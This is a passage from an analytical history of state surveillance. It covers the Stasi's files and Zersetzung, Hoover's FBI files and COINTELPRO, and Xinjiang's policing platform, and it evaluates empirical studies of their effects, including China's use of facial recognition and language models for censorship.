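Stasi officers also used the files for *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), the covert disruption of opponents' careers and relationships to demoralize them until they gave up political activity. A Stasi directive of January 1976 set out the methods, which included damaging a person's reputation by mixing true facts with believable false ones, arranging failures at work, and spreading suspicion within groups. These methods suited a government that wanted international respectability, because a dissident whose career and marriage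 had been ruined attracted less attention abroad than one in prison.

Zersetzung required detailed knowledge of private life. For example, an officer might learn from the file of a pastor organizing a peace group that he hopes for a better post and that a friend in the group resents him. The officer could then arrange for someone else to get the post and for the friend to hear that the pastor is an informant. In most of the cases described so far, the state enforced its decisions openly, through a tax demand or an arrest. Victims of Zersetzung often could not tell whether the state had done anything, which made it hard to complain or to warn others.

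The Stasi also collected about nine kilometres of Nazi-era records and used them against West German politicians, sometimes after altering documents. The West German minister for refugees, Theodor Oberländer, had to leave office in 1960 after one such campaign. J. Edgar Hoover's FBI also kept compromising files on politicians, but in its own country.

The Stasi could affect how people behaved without watching all of them. Its phone taps, for instance, mainly picked up diplomats and international calls, because most East Germans had no telephone. Jedlitschka argues that the belief in an all-seeing Stasi was crucial to the party's power, because people who did not know what the Stasi knew tended to obey. West Germany's Constitutional Court made a similar argument about its own country in 1983, but East Germans had much better reason to be careful.

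### The long-term effects of informants

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines whether living among informants changed people after the Stasi had gone. It compares trust, work and income after German reunification in 1990 between parts of East Germany that had more informants per head in the 1980s and parts that had fewer.

The Stasi may have recruited more informants in places where people already distrusted the government, so a simple comparison of counties would mislead. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Germany had fifteen districts, each with its own Stasi administration, and some recruited more heavily than others. Two similar counties a few kilometres apart could have different numbers of informants because they were under different district offices.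 The study combines this comparison with an instrumental variable, a statistical method used here to try to separate differences due to how the Stasi was organized from those due to local conditions.

Lichter and colleagues found that people in counties with more informants later had less trust in each other and in institutions. They counted political participation, such as voting, as a sign of trust in institutions. People in these counties also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. The researchers describe these economic effects as substantial and long-lasting.

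The main threat to this conclusion is that other things may also change at a district border. Each district had its own party leadership and its own share of state investment. If a district's leaders both recruited many informants and ran its factories badly, the estimated effect of informants could include the effects of bad management. With only fifteen districts, a few unusual ones could also strongly influence the results.

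Migration is another problem. In the 2016 version of the study, Lichter and colleagues found that more people left the heavily watched counties during the 1990s and 2000s. If those who left were more trusting or more enterprising than those who stayed, average trust and self-employment would fall even if nobody changed. Surveillance would still have caused some of this fall, but by changing where people live instead of how they think.

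The research design also changed over time. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), an early version, used state borders and reported fewer patents and larger population losses. Later versions moved to different outcomes, and researchers who can choose among many outcomes are more likely to find some effects by chance. But lower trust, higher unemployment and lower self-employment appear in every version from 2015 to 2021, which is reassuring.

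Like the comparison of Dutch towns, the study also cannot show the effect on the country as a whole, because every county had informants.

It is also unclear why trust fell. People may have learned to be careful while the Stasi existed, or they may have lost trust in the 1990s when they discovered who had informed on them. People in counties with more informants had more such discoveries to make. The evidence is good enough to take a lasting harm seriously, but not to say how much of it came from the surveillance itself.

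### Why the files did not save the regime

In the summer of 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans left through it. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while the assembled police and soldiers held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and by January the government had to dissolve the Stasi. Why did a state with so many informants fail to prevent this?

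The economist Timur Kuran had published a general answer earlier that year in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989). The paper starts from preference falsification, which means hiding one's real political opinion because expressing it is dangerous. People who dislike their government hide their opinion as long as the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. If a small event then makes the opposition look a little stronger, support for the government may collapse.

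The mechanism depends on how many others must already be protesting before a given person will join. Suppose ten people all dislike the government. Anna will protest alone, two others will join once two people are protesting, and the remaining seven will join at three, four, and so on up to nine. Anna protests, but nobody joins her because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. If one of the two people waiting for two protesters becomes slightly braver and will join just one, while everyone's opinion of the government stays the same, that person joins Anna. There are now enough protesters for the next person to join, and so on until all ten are protesting.

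Kuran pointed out in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people don't like hiding their preferences and are worse off when they do. This gives them a reason to stop as soon as it seems safe.

Informants told the Stasi a good deal about the discontent people voiced in private. But even a perfect record of private opinions would not have revealed how many others had to be marching before each person would join. People may not know this about themselves until they face the choice, and a better reader of the files could not have found information that nobody had.

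The political scientist Martin Dimitrov thinks dictators are less ignorant than this suggests. His *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), a study of communist Europe and China, distinguishes between ways of assessing discontent after people have shown it openly and more sophisticated ways of detecting it earlier, such as reading citizens' complaints. Someone who writes to the party about a leaking roof is volunteering information, and presumably still hopes for help. The government can therefore use complaints to learn about problems before they turn into protests, without anybody having to spy.

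Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* argues that some autocracies have used such methods to reduce the dictator's information problem, according to the publisher's summary at New Books Network. Its main cases are Bulgaria and China, so how well the methods worked in East Germany is a separate question. Good information did not guarantee a government's survival. China's communist government survived, but Bulgaria's lost power at about the same time as East Germany's.

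Jedlitschka blames the ageing SED leaders who received the reports. In this account, they did not react in time, could not make up their minds and gave the Stasi no clear goals. Its officers became indecisive too and lost their motivation.

The Stasi had the means to tell its leaders bad news. After the uprising of June 1953 took the party by surprise, the Stasi set up a group to report on the public mood. But leaders did not always want such reports. In 1957 the Stasi sharply cut the group back after a conflict between the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, and the minister for state security, Ernst Wollweber. Officers who saw this had some reason to be careful about what they reported.

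Even if East Germany's leaders had believed every report, they would have had few good options in 1989. Soviet tanks had put down the 1953 uprising, and Mikhail Gorbachev was not going to send them again. The government could not quickly fix the economy, and opening the borders would let people leave. The last two of the five steps from information to power were failing, because the leaders could not decide and the forces meant to enforce their decisions held back.

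These explanations fit together fairly well. The leaders knew that many people were unhappy, as Dimitrov's work would lead us to expect, and Jedlitschka explains why they did so little about it. Kuran's theory explains why the protests grew so fast once they started. None of them supports the idea that a better filing system would have saved the regime. Better files might have helped the Stasi identify more organizers, but by October the crowds were too large to stop by arresting them.

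### Reading the watchers' files

In the autumn of 1989, Stasi employees began burning and shredding their files. Citizens noticed smoke coming from the buildings and occupied the offices to stop the destruction. They entered the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. In February the East German government ordered the electronic records destroyed. Most were lost, but activists rescued about 20,000 disks, tapes and other devices.

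The occupiers also saved about 16,000 sacks and other containers of torn paper. By January 2026, archivists had pieced together about 1.74 million sheets by hand, from roughly 600 containers. An automated system recovered another 91,000 pages, but its scanners could not handle the volume and its software needed too much human help. The archive ended the contract for it in 2023. By tearing up the files, Stasi officers made them so laborious to read that, after 35 years, the contents of more than nine-tenths of the containers still have not been reconstructed.

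Germans had to decide what to do with the remaining files. Destroying them would have protected the people the Stasi had spied on from future misuse, as destroying census names would. But it would also have protected the officers and informants, and many victims wanted to find out what had happened to them. The Stasi Records Act of December 1991 kept the files, gave victims access to their own, and restricted access by intelligence services.

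Under the act, people can see and get copies of the files the Stasi kept on them, with information about other victims blacked out. They can also learn the real names behind the informants' code names. Public employers can check whether applicants once worked for the Stasi. Prosecutors and historians also have access for purposes the law defines. Parliament elected an independent commissioner to run the archive so that no government ministry controlled it.

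The law owes much to the West German arguments of the 1980s about people's control over their own data. It prohibits any use of the files that it does not specifically allow. The Stasi's victims had never agreed to have their data collected, but they could now decide whether to read it, and they took precedence over other users. Jedlitschka writes that no country had ever opened secret police files to the public so widely.

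Between 1991 and 2020 the archive received 7.35 million requests, according to a fact sheet from the BStU. Citizens asking to see files made 3.33 million of them, and another 3.45 million concerned checks on public employees and pension matters. The new state therefore made as much use of the archive as the people the Stasi had watched did, and some of the employees it checked lost their jobs.

Victims could use the files as evidence to claim compensation or a pension, or to clear their names. Reading them could also be painful. Vera Wollenberger, a dissident who had become a member of the federal parliament, learned that her husband had been reporting on her. Others found out that a friend they had suspected for years had told the Stasi nothing.

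Interest in the files has declined but not disappeared. The archive received 16,213 applications from citizens in the first half of 2025, according to dpa's *Thousands of Germans access Stasi files, 35 years after reunification* (2025). It finished scanning the 5.5 million F 16 cards in Berlin at the end of 2025 and is training AI to read the names and birth dates on them, so that staff can find people's files faster.

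## The FBI's files under J. Edgar Hoover

The Stasi watched ordinary citizens for a party whose leaders could control it. Elected politicians in the United States had more trouble controlling the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the national police and domestic intelligence agency. J. Edgar Hoover ran it from 1924 until he died in 1972, under eight presidents. Any of them could legally have fired him. After he turned seventy in 1965, he kept his job only because Lyndon Johnson had exempted him from compulsory retirement. Hoover's files helped him last so long, but it is hard to say how much.

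### Files kept out of the index

The FBI had a central index of names. In what the FBI called a name check, a clerk could look up a senator or a journalist and find every numbered document that mentioned them. But Congress could subpoena these documents, and senior officials at the Justice Department or the White House could ask to see them. Hoover therefore kept some papers in his own office, according to the historian Athan Theoharis's introduction to *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990). If nobody had numbered or indexed a paper, he could destroy it without leaving a gap in the records.

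Hoover's Official and Confidential file had 164 folders and about 17,700 pages when he died. It included derogatory information about John F. Kennedy, Eleanor Roosevelt and other prominent people, and records of illegal break-ins that Hoover had approved. The FBI's *J. Edgar Hoover's "Official & Confidential" Files* (2005) gives more innocent reasons for keeping papers there, such as convenience and the risk that leaks would ruin cases and reputations. It also states that only Hoover and his secretary, Helen Gandy, had access, though an internal FBI inquiry in 1975 named a second custodian, Erma Metcalf.

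Both women told the inquiry that people rarely consulted the file. They were loyal to Hoover, but their account is plausible because the central index was more useful for most purposes. Much of the documented political use of FBI information came from the ordinary files.

### Favours for presidents

The best evidence on Hoover's files comes from the Church Committee, the Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Its *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* describes requests to the FBI from presidents of both parties. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent him critical telegrams. Shortly before the 1964 election, an aide to Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI to check its files for the names of everyone who worked in the Senate office of Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, and the FBI reported on two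 of them.

Some name checks produced dull results. When seven senators criticized the bombing of North Vietnam in 1967, the White House received a memo on them that mentioned George McGovern's speech at a pacifist group's rally. But a name check could do harm, because the FBI passed on old allegations without investigating whether they were true.

Wiretaps were more useful. In 1961 and 1962 the FBI listened in on lobbyists and officials who were trying to influence a law on sugar imports. The FBI later judged that the taps had "contributed heavily" to the Kennedy administration's success in passing the law it wanted, though the bureau had an interest in saying so.

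Hoover also sent information that nobody had asked for. He once told Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, that a group planned to publish allegations about the private life of his brother, the president. This could have been a loyal warning, a reminder of how much Hoover knew, or both.

Presidents who accepted such favours gave the FBI more leverage over them. In 1967 an aide told Cartha DeLoach, a senior FBI official, that President Johnson wanted no record of a request for information about several officials. DeLoach made one anyway, because he thought White House instructions should be in writing. Recording the request was good administrative practice, but it also created evidence that the president had used the FBI for political purposes.

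Richard Nixon had particular reason to worry about such evidence. Between 1969 and 1971, the FBI tapped the phones of seventeen officials and journalists for his administration, supposedly to find out who was leaking secrets. William Sullivan, who had run domestic intelligence for Hoover, gave the logs to the Justice Department before leaving the FBI. In October 1971, Attorney General John Mitchell told Nixon about the handover and added that Hoover was "tearing the place up", according to the Nixon Library transcript *Conversation No. 587-3* (2006). Another of the library's transcripts shows that Nixon feared later that month that Hoover might "pull down the temple with him, including me".

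The British Library (2015) notes that Nixon, under pressure to make Hoover resign, summoned him twice, and that Hoover kept his job both times. Nixon's fear of Hoover was probably one reason, but Nixon also liked him. *Nixon and Hoover*, on nixontapes.org, notes that the two men agreed about most things and that Nixon rarely spoke harshly of Hoover on tape.

### What Congress feared

The FBI ran name checks on all newly elected governors and members of Congress. Its field offices summarized what they had on each person, and the official in charge said the summaries helped with "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI". Many members of Congress knew or suspected that the FBI had files on them. Andrew Young, a congressman from Georgia, testified that new members heard at orientation that seven agencies kept files on their private lives. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971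 that public men's freedom could be compromised as effectively "by the fear of surveillance as by the fact of surveillance".

Documents in which Hoover threatens to expose a particular member of Congress are much harder to find. Marquette University's *FBI (Federal Bureau of Investigation) Records* says only that many people believe he used his office file for blackmail. According to the Bookmate description of one of Theoharis's books, Theoharis has called Hoover an "indirect blackmailer". FBI insiders disagreed. John Mohr, who had run the FBI's administration, denied under oath that Hoover kept files for political purposes, while Sullivan said in a recorded interview that the office file contained derogatory information about prominent people. Mohr was defending an agency he had helped to run, and Sullivan had left it on bad terms with Hoover.

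Hoover may not have needed to threaten anybody. Suppose a congressman is considering a vote to cut the FBI's budget. He doesn't know what is in his file, but he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance it could end his career. Opposing the FBI would gain him little, so he votes for the budget. He would do the same if the file contained only newspaper clippings, as long as he couldn't check. This kind of uncertainty, which West Germany's Constitutional Court later worried would silence citizens, could also silence the people who were supposed to oversee the FBI.

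Many members of Congress approved of what the FBI was doing, so fear does not explain everything. In 1958 Hoover told the House subcommittee that controlled his budget about an "intensive program" to disrupt the Communist Party, and he gave the subcommittee more details in later years. An FBI official who attended several of these briefings said the members made no critical comment. In 1967 the Justice Department received about fifty letters a week from Congress demanding that it jail people like the Black activist Stokely Carmichael.

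In 1966 the chairman of a Senate subcommittee investigating electronic surveillance promised not to embarrass the FBI and agreed not to call its officials as witnesses. He may have been afraid of his FBI file, but the FBI was also very popular with voters, and attacking it could hurt even a politician with nothing to hide. We can't tell from the records how much each motive mattered.

### Martin Luther King and COINTELPRO

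The evidence of deliberate pressure on people outside the government is much stronger. In October 1963 Robert Kennedy allowed the FBI to tap the phones of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr., whom it suspected of taking advice from communists. The Church Committee found that the FBI also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms for nearly two years, apparently without telling Kennedy. One purpose was to collect material about King's private life so that he would be "completely discredited".

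In 1964 journalists told several senior officials that the FBI was offering them damaging material about King, including recordings. Nicholas Katzenbach, then acting attorney general, was shocked and told Johnson. He also confronted DeLoach, who denied it. Johnson promised to contact Hoover, but Katzenbach did not know whether he did. In November the FBI mailed King a recording with an anonymous letter that he and his advisers understood as urging him to kill himself. The FBI needed editors' help to destroy King's reputation, but they refused, and no major newspaper published what was on the tapes. King continued to lead the movement.

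Robert Kennedy's approval of the wiretap became a liability for him too. Newspaper columnists revealed it in May 1968, while he was running for president. When Attorney General Ramsey Clark asked Hoover who might have leaked the story, Hoover did not tell him that a Justice Department official had already confessed to DeLoach.

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI also ran COINTELPRO, a set of covert programmes to disrupt political groups. It began with the Communist Party and later included the Ku Klux Klan, Black organizations and opponents of the Vietnam War. The Church Committee concluded in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) that the programmes had disrupted lawful political activity. Some of the tactics directly used information from the FBI's files. For instance, the FBI gave the tax authorities the names and addresses of Communist Party leaders who had gone into hiding,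 because it knew they might have filed tax returns under false names or not filed at all.

A 1969 case from Chicago shows how the FBI could also use its files to mislead the people who supervised it. Agents proposed sending an anonymous letter to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a violent street gang, claiming that the Black Panthers planned to kill him. Their memo said the letter might lead to reprisals against the Panthers' leaders. When the Justice Department investigated COINTELPRO in 1974, it agreed to read only the FBI's own summaries. The summary of this memo said the letter would "hopefully drive a wedge" between the two groups, and left out the supposed plan to kill the gang leader. Like the emperor Justinian with his landlord minister, the Justice Department got its information from the people it needed to watch.

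### How the files came out

On the night of 8 March 1971, a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. It stole more than a thousand documents and sent copies to newspapers and two members of Congress. Both members returned their copies to the FBI. *The Washington Post* published a story about the documents later that month, although Attorney General John Mitchell had asked it not to.

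One of the stolen papers had the word COINTELPRO on it. Hoover formally ended the COINTELPRO programmes in late April, a decision the Church Committee attributes to the disclosures in the press. Carl Stern, a reporter for the television network NBC, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what the word meant, and obtained the first documents explaining it in December 1973.

The burglars could learn so much from a minor office because a paper bureaucracy has to send copies to the people who do the work. Even Hoover could not control all the copies. Under his "Do Not File" procedure, officials kept memos about break-ins out of the numbered records so they could destroy the memos later. But *Gentry Book on Hoover*, a set of notes on Curt Gentry's biography, says that the New York office kept a nearly complete record of its break-ins from 1954 to 1973.

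Hoover's staff were more successful at destroying a second set of office papers, his Personal and Confidential file. Richard Kleindienst, the acting attorney general when Hoover died, testified in 1975 that he had ordered the director's offices locked that day. Mohr testified that the order covered only Hoover's own room, according to Kevin Tiernan's summary of the hearing, *Inquiry Into the Destruction of Former FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover's Files*. Gandy had about 35 file drawers of papers moved to Hoover's house. She spent two months going through the papers before FBI employees destroyed them.

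Gandy swore that everything in these drawers was personal. Theoharis doubts it, because a few months before he died, Hoover had moved eight folders on FBI business from the personal file to the official one. One of them described the "Do Not File" procedure. Because the files were destroyed, nobody can now confirm or rule out the worst suspicions about blackmail.

The surviving records still gave the Church Committee detailed evidence against the FBI. The Senate set up the committee in January 1975, after the Watergate scandal and press reports of domestic spying by the CIA, and it could demand documents and question officials under oath. It found that the FBI put almost everything in writing, from major policies to daily reports. This practice had helped Hoover control his agents.

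Insiders also helped, though not always for noble reasons. Sullivan gave away the wiretap logs during his quarrel with Hoover. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command after Hoover's death, secretly guided a *Washington Post* reporter through Watergate. The National Security Archive (2005) attributes his leaks partly to bureaucratic tensions after Nixon brought in an outsider to run the FBI.

The Church Committee concluded that public exposure, or the threat of it, had ended abuses more often than the agencies' own reviews. Congress had been able to issue subpoenas all along, but it made serious use of that power against the FBI only after Hoover had died and burglars and journalists had shown it what to ask for.

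### How well the limits lasted

In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that required the FBI to have specific facts before it opened a full domestic security investigation. That year Congress limited future directors to a single ten-year term. The Senate also created a permanent intelligence committee, and the House created its own in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that purely domestic security wiretaps needed a warrant.

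The term limit has lasted best. Only one director, Robert Mueller, has served longer than ten years, and Congress had to pass a law in 2011 to let him stay for another two. But a president can still dismiss a director at any time. Donald Trump fired James Comey in 2017 while the FBI was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, more than two years early, after Trump announced a replacement. Directors now find it much harder to build the kind of power Hoover had. They may also find it harder to refuse a president, which matters because presidents asked for many of the abuses the Church Committee found.

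Levi's guidelines were easier to undo, because any later attorney general could rewrite them. Several did, and since 2008 agents have been able to begin a limited inquiry, called an assessment, without specific evidence of wrongdoing. The Church Committee had wanted Congress to limit domestic intelligence by law, but Congress never passed a general charter for the FBI.

The 1978 law survived, but the government has evaded it and Congress has weakened it. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some of Americans' international communications without court orders. *The New York Times* revealed this in 2005. Congress responded in 2008 by allowing the government to collect foreigners' communications from American companies, including their communications with Americans, without a court order for each target.

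The FBI can search some of this material by name. A surveillance court opinion published in 2023 describes one search covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Hoover's clerks would have needed a long time to check that many names. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify using them. This time, nobody had to break into an FBI office to expose the misuse, because government lawyers reported it to a court.

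## Digital policing in Xinjiang and the rest of China

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. From late 2016 the government detained large numbers of them in what it called a campaign against violent terrorism. Officials used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a computer system built by a state-owned military contractor, to decide whom to investigate. The system combines records and sensor data about the region's residents and sends officers the names of people it flags.

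Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organization obtained the phone app that officers use to communicate with the platform. With a Berlin security company, it reverse-engineered a version from November 2017 to see what the app required officers to do. Because the researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, they could study the app's forms, menus and code, but not the central system or its data on real people.

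### How the platform flagged people

The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones. It also appears to have drawn on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and petrol purchases, for which drivers had to swipe their identity cards. Officials added details such as height, blood type, car colour and religious practice, often during home visits. The platform linked all of this to each person's national identity number.

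Most of the rules for flagging people seem to have been simple. If someone other than a car's registered owner bought petrol for it, an officer had to find out why. The platform also flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "too long", or had a relative with a new phone number. Losing track of a phone was also a reason to investigate.

Officials also had a list of 36 types of people to watch for, including those who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door, or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours had no clear connection with terrorism. It could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced statistical methods.

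A flag started a task for an officer. When a household used too much electricity, for example, the app showed the officer the dates and meter readings. The officer then had to investigate, choose an explanation such as new appliances, renovation or farming from a menu, and say whether the police should look further. For other flags, officers searched people's phones or recorded their bank accounts and relatives. When a checkpoint recognized someone on a list, officers could receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

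One former detainee, whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall a week after his release. The police told him to keep away from public places and said the list changed every day. After he set off a second alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed home for weeks.

The app also gave senior officials more control over junior ones. It recorded officers' locations when they submitted information, and it scored their performance. In the occupied Netherlands, loosely supervised detectives in Utrecht had let many Jews go, but an officer in Xinjiang had to report back on each task. Officials who seemed disloyal risked detention themselves, especially if they belonged to an ethnic minority.

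### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June. Officials had dealt with most of them by the end of that week.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
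| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |

These figures leave 419 people unaccounted for, and some of the prefectures' numbers don't add up to the totals. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), and said the centres provided vocational training.

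The bulletin lists why officials had trouble following up. Some people had moved away, some phones were not registered under their users' real names, and some people were using the identity documents of the dead. Public officials and students were also "difficult to handle". The regional command told local officials to go house to house, with help from groups of ten households that shared responsibility for security.

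The platform could also produce lists in answer to particular questions. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's Bulletin No. 9 (2017) reports that at least 4,122 people had opened and closed accounts three or more times with the same identity card. According to a handwritten note, the bulletin was to go quickly to local party officials so that they could arrange to examine these people. A computer can produce such a list with little labor, but someone still has to find and question the people on it.

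Nobody outside the government knows exactly how many people it detained. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates of up to one million people in the camps, and SecurityWeek attributes the same figure to experts cited by the United Nations. The figure is an upper estimate of how many people were held at one time, not a count of everyone who passed through.

The number of police is also uncertain, because the central government keeps its surveillance data confidential. Xinjiang built a dense network of street-corner police stations, but there is no official total for the recruits who staffed them. The clearest figure is for other officials. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 people from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit households and report on them. Even with this many people, one official said that colleagues had worked so hard on the platform's tasks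 that their eyes were red.

### Minxin Pei's argument about labour

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) that surveillance throughout China depends more on people and party organization than on advanced technology. In a 2024 interview with The Diplomat about the book, Pei estimates from local data that the police's domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents, or roughly one for every 14,000 people. China would need 8.4 million agents to match the Stasi's share of the population. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Stasi's staff included bodyguards, passport officers and foreign spies.

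China can manage with so few agents because the Communist Party has a presence in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, Pei found that the secret police can mobilize millions of citizens as informants. The police watch particular people and places most closely.

Pei also points out that surveillance technology is easy to evade. People can switch off their phones, turn up the television while they talk, or wear masks, as some did during the November 2022 protests against pandemic lockdowns. Other governments can buy Chinese cameras, but Pei told China Leadership Monitor that "they cannot import the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, which recruits the informants.

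Pei's evidence comes from local government reports, police gazettes, leaked documents and interviews with exiles. It shows that the system needs a lot of labour, but it doesn't settle how much the technology adds. In Xinjiang, switching off a phone to avoid surveillance could itself attract an officer's attention. If a police force has only one agent for every 14,000 people, good information about where to send its agents may be especially valuable.

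### Facial recognition and later protests

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of facial recognition. They combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition from 2013 to 2019, and compared changes over time across prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces.

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more incidents than usual in one quarter (one standard deviation), its police signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. The estimate nearly doubled when the researchers used only the variation in unrest predicted from the weather.

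It is harder to find out whether the purchases prevented later protests. Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison between prefectures could make it look as if the technology caused the unrest. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, which affects whether people gather but does not depend on what the police have bought. They estimated how many incidents to expect in each prefecture from the local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether conditions that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

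A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the effect of favourable conditions by about a quarter, so conditions that would otherwise have produced 20 extra incidents would produce about 15. This estimate is imprecise, because the published standard errors are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about half. Under average conditions, the technology made hardly any difference.

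Surveillance cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but facial recognition had a larger effect when combined with more cameras. A camera records a crowd, and the software can help the police identify the people in it. Police departments also hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. This suggests that the software replaced some patrol work, which we would not expect from Pei's account.

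The weather was close to random, but police departments' earlier purchases of facial recognition were not, so the departments that bought it may also have improved in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked some alternative explanations. They found that purchases by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, and that neither past unrest nor police hiring explained the result. They also caution that their findings do not mean China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

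### Arrests in place of welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, asks how better information changes what a dictatorship does. In Xu's argument, citizens hide their political views (preference falsification), so the government cannot tell determined opponents from the mildly dissatisfied. It may then fund welfare and public services for everyone, so that the mildly dissatisfied have less reason to join a protest. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper than funding services for everyone.

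Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China built in stages. It connected local population databases, tracked identity cards and searched the internet for sensitive keywords. When a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

About 40 prefectures had completed the first stage by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in counties in the two groups between 1994 and 2007. After 2005, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in the early group, depending on the statistical method. These figures exclude most of the cost of the Golden Shield itself, which the central government paid.

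Welfare spending rose more slowly in the early counties. Relative to the others, the average early county spent about 29 million yuan more on security, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. The welfare and agriculture gaps together were larger than the extra security spending, so Xu argues that local governments were not simply short of money.

To study political arrests, Xu used a later stage of the project, in which 660 counties received camera systems in three waves between 2008 and 2012. These counties averaged about 0.1 more known political prisoners per year, compared with an average of 0.13 for all counties. The result remained when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. By 2017 the difference had disappeared, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

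The evidence on arrests is more convincing than the evidence on welfare. The government spread the camera trials across all provinces, and past political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. By contrast, the ministry had commended the 40 early prefectures for excellent work, so they may have had more ambitious police departments that would have won larger budgets anyway. The spending data also end only two years after the first stage. For the later stage, Xu found slower growth in hospital beds and some crops, but no change in welfare centres or pupil numbers. Harvests are a poor measure of government generosity because they also grow more slowly where cities expand onto farmland.

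An extra 0.1 prisoners a year in each of 660 counties is about 66 people a year. In southern Xinjiang, officials sent more than 200 times as many people to camps in a single week. Xu's theory predicts that a government with better information will arrest more people but will target its determined opponents. In Xinjiang, the government had unusually detailed information and still detained people for having ordinary apps.

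### Language models in censorship and policing

The Golden Shield's keyword searches could miss criticism that avoided the listed words. For example, a keyword filter may not flag a post that praises a mayor's "superb engineering" beside a photograph of a collapsed bridge, but a language model that can also interpret images may detect the sarcasm.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) reports in *The Party's AI* (2025) that the Chinese authorities use language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. ASPI also describes AI in use throughout the criminal justice system, from policing to courts. It tested Chinese models with 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censored images as well as text. Other AI systems already scan and delete online posts within seconds, according to StratNews Global's *China Turns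 AI Into Global Control Machinery*.

In Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (March 2026), Fergus Ryan, who took part in ASPI's research, described Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot as part of an AI ecosystem designed to expand state control. Both are commercial products, so ordinary users receive answers that the state has influenced. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) argues that this allows the government to shape people's views instead of only deleting what they write. The government can therefore gain power from a question-answering system both by asking it about citizens and by controlling what it tells them.

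This evidence shows that the authorities use language models, but it contains little information about the results. Researchers can find out what a model refuses to discuss by testing it with 200 images, but that doesn't show whether the refusals prevent protests. To measure that effect, they would need a comparison like Beraja and colleagues', with data on which police departments adopted language models and when.

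Few institutions in China could demand such data. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, answers only to the Communist Party and does not have to report its surveillance to any other government agency. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the Xinjiang platform with five systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. It finds centralized government data and weak oversight in democracies as well as autocracies, though six case studies cannot show how much each feature matters.

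### Knowing and acting

No study separates the effects of China's information and its police, because the government expanded both together. The available evidence suggests that their relative importance differed between Xinjiang and the rest of China.

The scale of the detentions in Xinjiang seems to have depended mostly on the government's willingness and ability to act. Official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the authorities had camps to hold them and enough staff to follow up thousands of names in a week. The rules for choosing people were so crude that officials could probably have filled the camps from paper lists of passport holders and mosque donors. But incomplete information also limited the detentions. Officials could not immediately detain nearly a quarter of the people the platform flagged, at least partly because they could not find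 or identify them.

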